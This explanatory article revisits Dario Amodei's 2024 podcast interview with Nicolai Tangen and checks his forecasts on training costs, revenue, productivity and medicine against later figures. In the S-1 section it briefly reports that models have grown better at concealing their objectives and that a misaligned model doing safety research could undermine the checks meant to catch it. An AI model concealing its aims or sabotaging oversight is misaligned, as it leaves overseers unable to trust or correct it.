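# Dario Amodei's 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen on the podcast In Good Company

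## What was this interview, and how did Amodei present Anthropic in it?

In June 2024 Nicolai Tangen interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in Oslo for his podcast, In Good Company. Tangen is chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that manages the country's sovereign wealth fund. The 71-minute interview covered the cost of training AI models, the economy, relations between states, catastrophic risk and Anthropic itself. NBIM released the episode, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), on 26 June.

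The fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests Norway's oil and gas revenue abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017) gives its purpose as building wealth "for current and future generations". It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. In April 2024 it was worth about $1.6 trillion and held shares in nearly 9,000 companies, according to Prakash (2024), in *The CEO of Norway's $1.6 trillion sovereign wealth fund*. Daily Sabah put its share of the world's listed stocks at about 1.5%.

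Tangen started the podcast in 2022. His guests run large companies, most of which the fund partly owns. Norges Bank Investment Management's *In Good Company* presents the series as a way for the public to learn about those companies and about NBIM's role as an owner. Prakash noted that Tangen usually opens by stating the size of the fund's stake in the guest's company. The fund had no stake in Anthropic, so Tangen introduced it as a company backed by Amazon and Google.

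The fund could not invest in Anthropic because the company's shares did not trade on any exchange. The fund's mandate did not permit general investment in unlisted companies, as IPE, a magazine for pension investors, explained. Norges Bank, the central bank, argued for changing this in *Investment strategy for the Government Pension Fund Global unlisted equities*. It asked for permission to put up to 5% of the fund, about $80 billion, into private equity, Reuters reported. The government refused on 12 April 2024, when it sent parliament the annual review that Norway's Ministry of Finance summarised in *The Government Pension Fund white paper 2024*. The finance minister cited higher fees, less transparency and the need for broad political agreement. Tangen, who had wanted the change, interviewed Amodei two months later.

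Amodei had studied physics and then computational neuroscience. He worked at Baidu, Google and, for five years, OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Around the end of 2020 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. When Tangen asked whether safety was the reason, Amodei said more generally that the group had its own vision, trusted one another, and believed both in the scaling hypothesis (the view that models keep getting more capable as computing power and data increase) and in the importance of safety. He said Anthropic was three and a half years old, had about 600 staff and had raised a little over $8 billion. Its product was Claude, a family of language models.

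Norges Bank Investment Management's page for the episode gives the place of recording but no date, though two remarks in the interview narrow it down. Tangen mentions a recent announcement by Apple and OpenAI, which came on 10 June 2024. Amodei says that by the time the episode airs, Anthropic will have released a new model, probably the most powerful in the world, and that its mid-tier models will now do what used to require the strongest one. He does not name the new model, but the description fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-tier model that Anthropic released on 20 June and that beat its larger predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, on most of the company's published tests. If he meant that model, the two men recorded the interview between 10 and 20 June.

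### The company Amodei described

Tangen brought up the Apple deal to ask how AI would become part of everyday products. Amodei turned to workplace use, saying that Anthropic thought of itself more as a supplier to businesses than to consumers. He compared a chatbot in a company to a very smart person pulled in off the street, who can give advice but knows nothing about the firm. He wanted something closer to a colleague who had worked there for years, and Anthropic was working towards this by connecting Claude to companies' databases and internal tools and having it cite its sources.

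Amodei also chose examples to suit Tangen, an investor. He listed investing and trading next to drug development as uses for the coming models, and he took his first illustration of why interpretability matters from finance. Interpretability is research that looks inside a model to find out why it produces what it does. Suppose an investor tests whether a model can forecast markets by giving it prices and accounts up to the end of 2019 and asking what happens next. The model's training text may well include the news of 2020, so a correct answer could be recall. As Amodei put it, "It knows the future." The test would overstate the model's forecasting ability, and the investor would discover the mistake only later, with real money. Amodei suggested that interpretability might show whether the model was deducing the answer or remembering it.

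This problem affects anyone who tests trading strategies on past data. Interpretability was still mostly a hope as a remedy in 2024, and a minute later Amodei guessed that researchers understood maybe 3% of how such models work. Investors can also use a cruder check that doesn't require interpretability, testing the model only on events later than its training data, but this leaves them with little market history to test on.

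Amodei also presented Claude's manner as a selling point. Anthropic had put a lot of engineering into what he called Claude's character, and he said people found the Claude models warmer and more human than rival systems, some of which sounded robotic. Tangen asked whether this meant jokes, politeness or red hearts in the text. Amodei said Anthropic tried to avoid too many emojis because they get annoying. Much of the work, he said, was removing verbal tics, such as the stock apology that begins by reminding users they are speaking to an AI language model. He cited comments from Twitter users but offered no measurements here.

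Amodei briefly described Anthropic's long-term goal as "to make sure all of this goes well". The company was a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. He called its strategy a race to the top. In a race to the bottom, companies cut corners to avoid losing to competitors who do. Amodei thought the reverse could also happen, with one company adopting a higher standard and others following because they admire it, because their employees and the public push them to, or because the law eventually requires it. His examples were Anthropic's interpretability work and its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for testing stronger models for catastrophic risk.

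Amodei's best evidence was Anthropic's scaling policy, adopted in September 2023. He said Google and OpenAI had since put similar frameworks in place, while Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were reportedly considering them. He also pointed out that OpenAI published an interpretability result a few weeks after Anthropic published a similar one. This is weak evidence, because such research takes months, so OpenAI must have been well into its own work before it saw Anthropic's. Amodei added that other companies had since given interpretability a higher priority internally, which would be better evidence, but he named none of them. Interpretability is also an easy case, because a lab that publishes such research gains prestige and loses few sales. A better test of the theory would be a standard that requires a company to give something up. A scaling policy can do that, since a company that keeps to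 it may have to hold back a model, but Anthropic's policy had not yet been tested this way, because by Amodei's account none of its models had reached a level of serious concern.

Tangen asked whether Anthropic was presenting itself as the good guys. (An automated transcript of Norges Bank Investment Management's recording credits this question to Amodei, but it is clearly Tangen's.) Amodei replied that he "wouldn't say anything that grandiose". He said he thought more in terms of incentives and structures than of good guys and bad guys, and wanted to change the incentives so that everyone could be good. Much later, Tangen asked whether people in the industry liked each other. Amodei acknowledged that not every company took safety equally seriously, but declined to say which. He thought criticizing specific companies was appropriate only once a standard had become normal across the industry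 and somebody was still ignoring it. Although Amodei spoke modestly, the strategy still requires Anthropic to behave better than its rivals, since otherwise they would have nothing to copy.

Anthropic wanted to do things its own way, but it depended on Amazon and Google, which owned shares in it, supplied its chips and data centres, and sold Claude to their cloud customers. Amodei compared these partnerships to a layered cake in which each side provides some of the layers, and said that working with two such partners kept Anthropic flexible and as independent as possible. Having two suppliers did give Anthropic an alternative if it lost one, but losing both would be far harder to withstand, since he estimated that more than 80% of its spending went on computing power.

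Amodei said the company's culture came from physics. Several founders had trained as physicists, and their rule was to "do the stupid, simple thing that works" and push it as far as it would go. He applied this to engineering, to safety methods and to the race to the top, an idea he said anyone can state in a sentence or two. Anthropic hired scientists who had spent perhaps a month on AI. It also looked for public-spirited people, by which he meant those who care about the company's impact and accept that it has to be commercial to be "close enough to the center of this" to have one. He admitted that such people get harder to find as a company grows, and that the speed of hiring had worried him at first.

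### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Tangen could not have bought Anthropic shares in 2024. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to describe itself to prospective shareholders. A company must file this document with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

The mission in Anthropic's filing is essentially the one Amodei described in Oslo, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance this mission against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects.

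On governance, Amodei told Tangen only about Anthropic's corporate form, not how control of the company is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares get one vote per share and cannot outvote the founders, even together. Non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", which presumably include Amazon and Google. If so, this arrangement supports Amodei's claim about independence better than his own argument did.

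It is less clear how much the trust could do in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic has made some commitments that do cost money: at least 5% of its stock will go to a public benefit fund, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

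In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages on risk in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei had named the same dangers in Oslo, misuse by people and harmful action by the models themselves, but the filing is more specific about the second. Claude now writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic concedes that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

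Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz thought the same document played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned, and a single mention of extinction is enough for that purpose.

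The filing's account of competition is the hardest part to reconcile with the Oslo interview. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises even if no other company does, but it will take the most demanding step, slowing the development of the strongest models, only if the rest of the industry does too. In 2024 Amodei described one company moving first and pulling the others along. This is not a complete reversal, because he also expected the law to complete that process.

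### The listing, and the fund as customer

Despite this, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about ten times the total it had raised by the time of the interview. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day up 17%.

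Singapore's state fund GIC was by then one of Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The Norwegian fund had to wait for Anthropic's listing. It is not publicly known whether the fund has bought shares since, because its latest list of holdings, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Oljefondets investeringer* (2026), shows the position on 30 June. It probably has or will, because it stays close to global share indices. Tangen gave that reason in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen* when he said the fund would have to buy some shares in the rocket company SpaceX, which was about to list in June 2026. He still wants access to unlisted companies, as Teige (2026) reported in *Who Rules Norway’s Oil Fund?* four days after Anthropic's listing.

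NBIM did become a customer, and Anthropic published a customer story about it in October 2025. By April 2026, around half of NBIM's 700 employees were writing their own software tools with Claude, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). Staff use the tools to monitor 7,000 companies for financial and ethical risks, prepare for meetings and rehearse contract negotiations. NBIM does not yet let AI make investment decisions, because the tools still make errors. Tangen drives much of this himself. In *Attacking on all sides*, an account of NBIM's use of AI, he compares himself to a wasp because he pesters his staff about it. His enthusiasm is relevant context for the 2024 episode, although he did press Amodei when the answers were vague.

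### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* attacked Anthropic's account of itself on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

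The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition. In the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say that it led the effort, and count more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some have a commercial interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival AI company xAI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also picks out Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. He signed alongside Nate Soares, who wants the race to superintelligence stopped. These people can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what a safe company would do.

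Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement publicly. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's comment to Tangen, when discussing hiring, that a company has to be commercial and near the centre of the field to have any influence over how things go. The signatories complain that being near the centre now means trying to build self-improving AI before anyone else does. Whether Amodei's defence still works depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's precautions faster than they try to match its models. In Oslo he could point to rivals that had written similar policies, but to none that had given up a lead to follow them.

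## What did Amodei say training would cost, and who would profit?

Tangen asked how far off artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) was. Amodei said he no longer thought of it as arriving at a single moment, because models were improving smoothly. In Norges Bank Investment Management's recording, he then said that a current model cost about $100 million to train and that some models already in training cost more like $1 billion. He thought the figure would reach $10 billion or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

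If spending rose that far, and if algorithms and chips kept improving at their current pace, Amodei saw a good chance that models would by then be "better than most humans at most things". If spending falls short of his forecast, this prediction about capability will be untested rather than refuted.

Tangen asked Amodei whether he really meant a $10 billion model the following year. Amodei said that training on roughly that scale could start sometime in 2025. Tangen pointed out that few could compete at that scale and that Anthropic did not have that much money. Amodei replied that it had raised an amount of roughly that order and was always interested in raising more. He expected plenty of smaller companies to build on the large models or make small ones.

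Two months earlier, Amodei had given a lower forecast on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. His figures for current models and those in training were about the same, but he expected training to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In Oslo, he extended the forecast by a year and added a figure ten times higher.

The higher figure made the headlines. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quoted the forecast with its condition and gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example of a $100 million model, though Amodei had named none. One reader compared the forecast to predicting that the site's next article would have between 400 and 40,000 words. Another bet that nobody would train a $10 billion model before 2030, because companies would refine their methods on $1 billion models until they were sure a bigger one would pay. ITPro's *$100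 billion to build an AI model?* opened by saying that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", a much weaker claim than Amodei's, and gave his dates further down.

Costs have to grow tenfold every year to get from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study for the AI research group Epoch AI published three weeks before the episode, found that the cost of the final training run had grown far more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It estimated costs for 45 models, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when they came out.

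| Year | Tenfold growth a year | 2.4-fold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $240 million |
| 2026 | $10 billion | $580 million |
| 2027 | $100 billion | $1.4 billion |

At the slower rate, a run would cost $10 billion in about 2029 and $100 billion in about 2032. Even 3.1-fold growth, the top of the study's range, gives only $3 billion in 2027. The accounting method matters somewhat more. Cottier and colleagues counted only electricity and the share of the chips' working life that each run used up. When they priced the same runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate. Amodei knew what his own company was about to spend, so he may have had good reason to expect faster growth than in the past, but he was forecasting a sharp break from the trend.

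### A run, a year's bill and a cluster

People use "the cost of training" for three amounts. The first is the cost of a single training run. The second is everything a company spends on compute in a year, including experiments and serving customers. The third is the price of a cluster, the large group of connected chips that runs all this work.

A training run costs far less than the cluster it uses. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If its owner writes off the whole site over five years and one run occupies all of it for three months, the run uses a twentieth of the site's life. It therefore costs about $1.9 billion, plus some $200 million to operate the site. Tom's Hardware overlooked this difference when it judged Amodei's $100 billion figure to be on track, partly because OpenAI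 and Microsoft were reportedly planning a data centre at that price.

Amodei's forecast was for single training runs, and it has been too high so far. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which use the narrow accounting method. The most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put GPT-4's cost at $100 million. Ten times that would be $1 billion, a tenth of Amodei's lower figure. But the leading companies publish little about their runs, so Epoch AI may have missed a larger one.

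A training run can't cost more than the company's whole budget for compute, so company accounts give an upper limit. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's spending on training in 2025 at $4.1 billion. That covers all the computing for its research and development, so Anthropic did not carry out a $10 billion run that year. It could hardly have started one late in 2025 and finished it by the following summer either, because its entire compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

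The final runs were probably a small part of that $4.1 billion. Before a company trains the model it will release, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate that final runs took about $500 million, or 10%, of the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of final runs from the computation each model needed, the likely efficiency of the chips and the hourly rental price. Final runs came to about 12% of the total at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was similar, its final runs in 2025 cost between $400 million and $950 million in total. Three companies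 are a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the share would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

OpenAI had more to spend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Even if OpenAI used all of this for research and none to serve customers, a tenth of it would be $5 billion.

Amodei's figures are a much better forecast of a leading company's yearly compute bill. Josh You reported for Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending keeps quadrupling each year, its annual rate will pass $100 billion during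 2027. Anthropic could then afford a $10 billion training run within the period Amodei gave, though a $100 billion run would take most of the year's budget.

Some of the recent increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on capacity rented at short notice. It told investors in its amended S-1 that such capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

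A $10 billion cluster is no longer remarkable. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 billion buys about a quarter of a gigawatt, and $100 billion buys about 2.6 gigawatts.

### Cheaper models, more chip makers and synthetic data

Tangen asked how rising costs fit with the efficient, low-cost models coming from companies such as Mistral in France. Amodei described a curve with cheap, fast models at one end and expensive, capable ones at the other. He said progress moves the whole curve outward, so "we can do more with less" and even more by spending more. A model small enough for a phone might soon outperform the best model of 2024, but the best model by then would be better still.

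Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its compute costs rose steeply over the same period.

Leaders may find it harder to stay ahead of followers than Tangen's remark about the race suggested. If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from others can avoid much of the expense. As one way of doing this, Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's relatively high share for final runs would fit a company that saves on exploration, but Z.ai's lower share would not, and they consider the evidence inconclusive.

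Tangen noted that Nvidia now launched a new generation of chips every year instead of every two. Amodei attributed this to the importance of chips and to competition, since Google and Amazon were making their own and Anthropic worked with both. He refused to say how far behind Nvidia they were, but didn't think it was "only about NVIDIA anymore". Google and Amazon were Anthropic shareholders, which gave him a reason to be polite about their chips, but Anthropic's later spending commitments support his view. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, lists commitments from a draft of the filing: at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, and about $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips. Anthropic also had agreements worth up to $84.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity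 from Elon Musk's xAI, but could cancel most of these with 90 days' notice.

Amodei chose data as the biggest constraint, over chips, talent, algorithms and electricity. Models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. He expected synthetic data, which models generate themselves, to solve the problem. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. The result of each game helped show which moves were good, and as the program improved, it played better games to learn from. It ended up stronger than any human player.

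Amodei thought something similar could work for language models. The analogy is good for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. It is weaker for an essay or a business plan, because no rule determines how good it is.

By 2026 Anthropic was instead telling investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Synthetic data may have contributed to this constraint, since a company that uses it to solve its data problem needs computing power to generate it. Denain and Wu count synthetic data among the things companies pay for before the final run.

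### Tenfold a year

When Tangen asked him to put a number on productivity, Amodei answered in terms of revenue. He said he wasn't an economist, but that AI companies' revenues seemed to be growing roughly tenfold a year. He could imagine them reaching hundreds of billions of dollars in two to three years and eventually trillions, which no company had ever reached.

Checking this requires distinguishing booked revenue, which is what a company actually earned over a period, from a run rate, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year. At a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher. According to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Its booked revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, about twelve times that of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it booked $17.0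 billion, again about twelve times as much as a year earlier.

Tenfold growth was therefore a good forecast for Anthropic but too high for the industry. Epoch AI calculated that since each company reached a run rate of $1 billion, Anthropic had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. Combining the two removes the effect of one company taking customers from the other. Their joint run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August, or about 4.5-fold a year. These totals are a little rough because Anthropic books the full price customers pay for sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its own share.

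Amodei's forecast of "hundreds of billions" has nevertheless come close to being met. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion a year by August 2026. Amodei's three years end in mid-2027. His comparison with what "no company" had reached suggests that he meant a single company, in which case the forecast is much further from being met.

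It is unclear whether growth will continue at this pace. The surge in 2026 may have come largely from coding agents, according to You and Bye. These programs write software with little supervision, and they became much more useful when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Revenue also jumped after the launch of ChatGPT, then slowed as the new customers settled in. If each advance in ability opens up another market as large as coding, fast growth can continue for as long as the models keep improving. If coding was an unusually good market, growth will slow sooner. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI released a strong one, and he expects growth to pick up again.

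### Who gets the money

Tangen also asked whether chip makers, AI companies, cloud companies or the businesses that use AI would make the most money. Amodei said that all of them would make money and that the total might be so large that the split hardly mattered. Chip makers were earning the most in 2024 because a company has to buy chips before it can train a model, and train the model before it can sell anything. He therefore called chip makers' valuations a leading indicator, those of AI companies a present indicator, and those of businesses further down the chain a lagging one.

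Most of Anthropic's revenue still goes to its suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, close to 60% of revenue. Compute made up about 57% of operating expenses that quarter, compared with the share above 80% that Amodei had given earlier. The operating expenses also included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure used. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net losses were far larger, at about $42 billion for 2025 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but most of this is an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As the estimated value of the shares rose, Anthropic owed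 the noteholders more, and it had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz regards the company as profitable and points to its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

When Tangen brought up Nvidia's market value of $3 trillion, nearly twice the size of the fund, Amodei said Nvidia was worth so much because AI companies were buying chips in the expectation that future models would earn a great deal. That revenue did not yet exist. He said all of this could be "a bust" if the models stopped getting better. He was betting against a bust by running Anthropic, but he didn't think anyone knew what would happen.

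Much of the revenue has since arrived, which makes the bust he described less likely, but the amount at stake has grown even faster. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is some 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Payments are spread over about two decades, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But Almazora reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. A slowdown in growth could therefore hurt Anthropic even if its models kept improving. Its suppliers' finances are under strain too. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta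 and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Investors became nervous that autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November. In Amodei's account, falling chip shares should be an early sign of trouble for everyone else. But Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political limits on data centres, all of which could be concerns even if the models kept improving. Anthropic also completed its record share sale while chip shares were falling.

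In August, before the fall began, Tangen had warned about the fund's exposure to AI shares. He has limited control over that exposure, because when AI companies make up more of the world's stock market, they also make up more of a fund that follows it.

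## What did he expect AI to do to economies and to relations between countries?

When Tangen asked about productivity, Amodei first forecast AI companies' revenue. Tangen replied that this was money for the companies and asked again what AI would do for productivity in society. Amodei said that it depended on how much AI replaced things people already did and how much it did new things. He gave no percentage in Norges Bank Investment Management's recording. For everyday work he imagined a virtual assistant, "like a chief of staff for everyone". He said that he had a chief of staff to help with whatever landed on his desk, but most people did not.

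He gave no number, so productivity statistics can't prove him wrong, but they show no sign of a leap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Researchers who study particular kinds of work find much larger gains, from 14% to 50% according to Caixin Global (2026), in a machine-written summary of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Large gains on some tasks can add little to overall productivity. If AI makes people 25% faster at tasks that fill a tenth of their working day, it frees only 2% of the day, and the economy gains only if they put that time to use.

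Amodei reasoned that large productivity gains should lower inflation, because "the dollar would go further". When Tangen asked by how much, Amodei suggested that Tangen, as the expert, make the prediction himself. The reasoning is sound once the gains arrive, but until then companies building data centres push prices up by competing for chips, electricity and builders. The price of AI itself, by contrast, is falling. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

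### Medicine and the extra ten years

Amodei's largest hopes were for biology. He asked Tangen to imagine a million copies of a model as good as a Nobel Prize-winning scientist or the head of drug discovery at a big pharmaceutical company. His examples of what such people invent were CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and CAR-T therapies, which alter a patient's immune cells so that they attack cancer. He thought there were "probably dozens of discoveries like that lying around", and that so many copies might make some very old diseases curable.

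This assumes that biology is mainly short of talented people. Where it is, a million more would help enormously. But biologists also spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond, and extra copies of a model can't shorten those waits much.

When Tangen pressed for dates, Amodei guessed that AI systems would be capable of such discoveries in two to three years, between mid-2026 and mid-2027. He guessed that they would be making them in five years, in about 2029, and that the resulting treatments would be through the regulatory system five years after that, in about 2034. He said he was "just pulling things out of my hat" and knew little about drug discovery. He was bolder in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years.

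The models' scientific knowledge has improved about as fast as he expected. In Oslo he compared current models to early undergraduates and expected the next ones to approach graduate level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 95.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions that most non-experts get wrong. Anthropic's Mythos Preview answered 83% of a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. But all of these questions had known answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model could have invented CRISPR.

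According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models for reading the literature, writing and coding, among other tasks. These uses are closer to the work of the chief of staff than to that of the million Nobel laureates.

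The last five years of Amodei's timetable look optimistic. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. It had a candidate in about 18 months, by early 2021, but the results of a mid-stage trial came out in *Nature Medicine* only in 2025. AI had shortened the discovery stage, which was already shorter than testing. Patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients across all its groups, and the drug still needed larger trials.

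Amodei came closest to a number for the whole economy when he supposed that medicine might add ten years to people's productive lives, which he said could be a sixth of the economy. He seems to have assumed a fifty-year working life, so the extra ten years would be a sixth of the new total of sixty. Compared with the old economy, the gain would be 20%. Tangen put it at 15% and asked whether that was realistic. Amodei replied, "I can tell a story where it's possible."

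The argument holds only if people work the extra years instead of retiring, produce as much at 72 as the average worker does, and find employers who invest enough to equip them. The gain would also come slowly. If everyone's working life became ten years longer overnight, one more age group would stay at work each year, and the workforce would take a decade to reach its new size. This would add about 1.8% a year to growth for ten years and nothing afterwards. None of it would be a productivity gain in the strict sense, because people would work more hours over their lives without producing more per hour.

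This also conflicts with his other forecast. If models are better than most humans at most things by 2027, ten more years of human work may be worth far less than a sixth of the economy.

### Jobs

Tangen never asked about unemployment, but within a year it had become one of the main things Amodei warned about in public. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in January 2026 at Davos, where he appeared with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a podcast with both men, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Amodei still expected AI to help cure cancer but also spoke of "immense and grave risks".

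Amodei's two positions are compatible, because an AI assistant for everyone would make an experienced manager more productive partly by doing work that a junior employee would have done. In Oslo he described this from the manager's point of view.

His deadline runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index includes a 20% fall in entry-level jobs, which is the direction he predicted, though employers also cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Its researchers concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But a company can decide to hire fewer juniors long before a model can fully replace one.

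### The closed loop and corporate power

Amodei saw a more immediate problem among his own customers, the most eager of whom were often other Silicon Valley technology companies. He worried about a "closed loop" in which an AI company supplies an AI legal company, which supplies an AI productivity company, and so on. Tangen asked whether this meant only the most highly educated people would use the technology, and Amodei said "Exactly". He had also noticed how little language models had reached sub-Saharan Africa.

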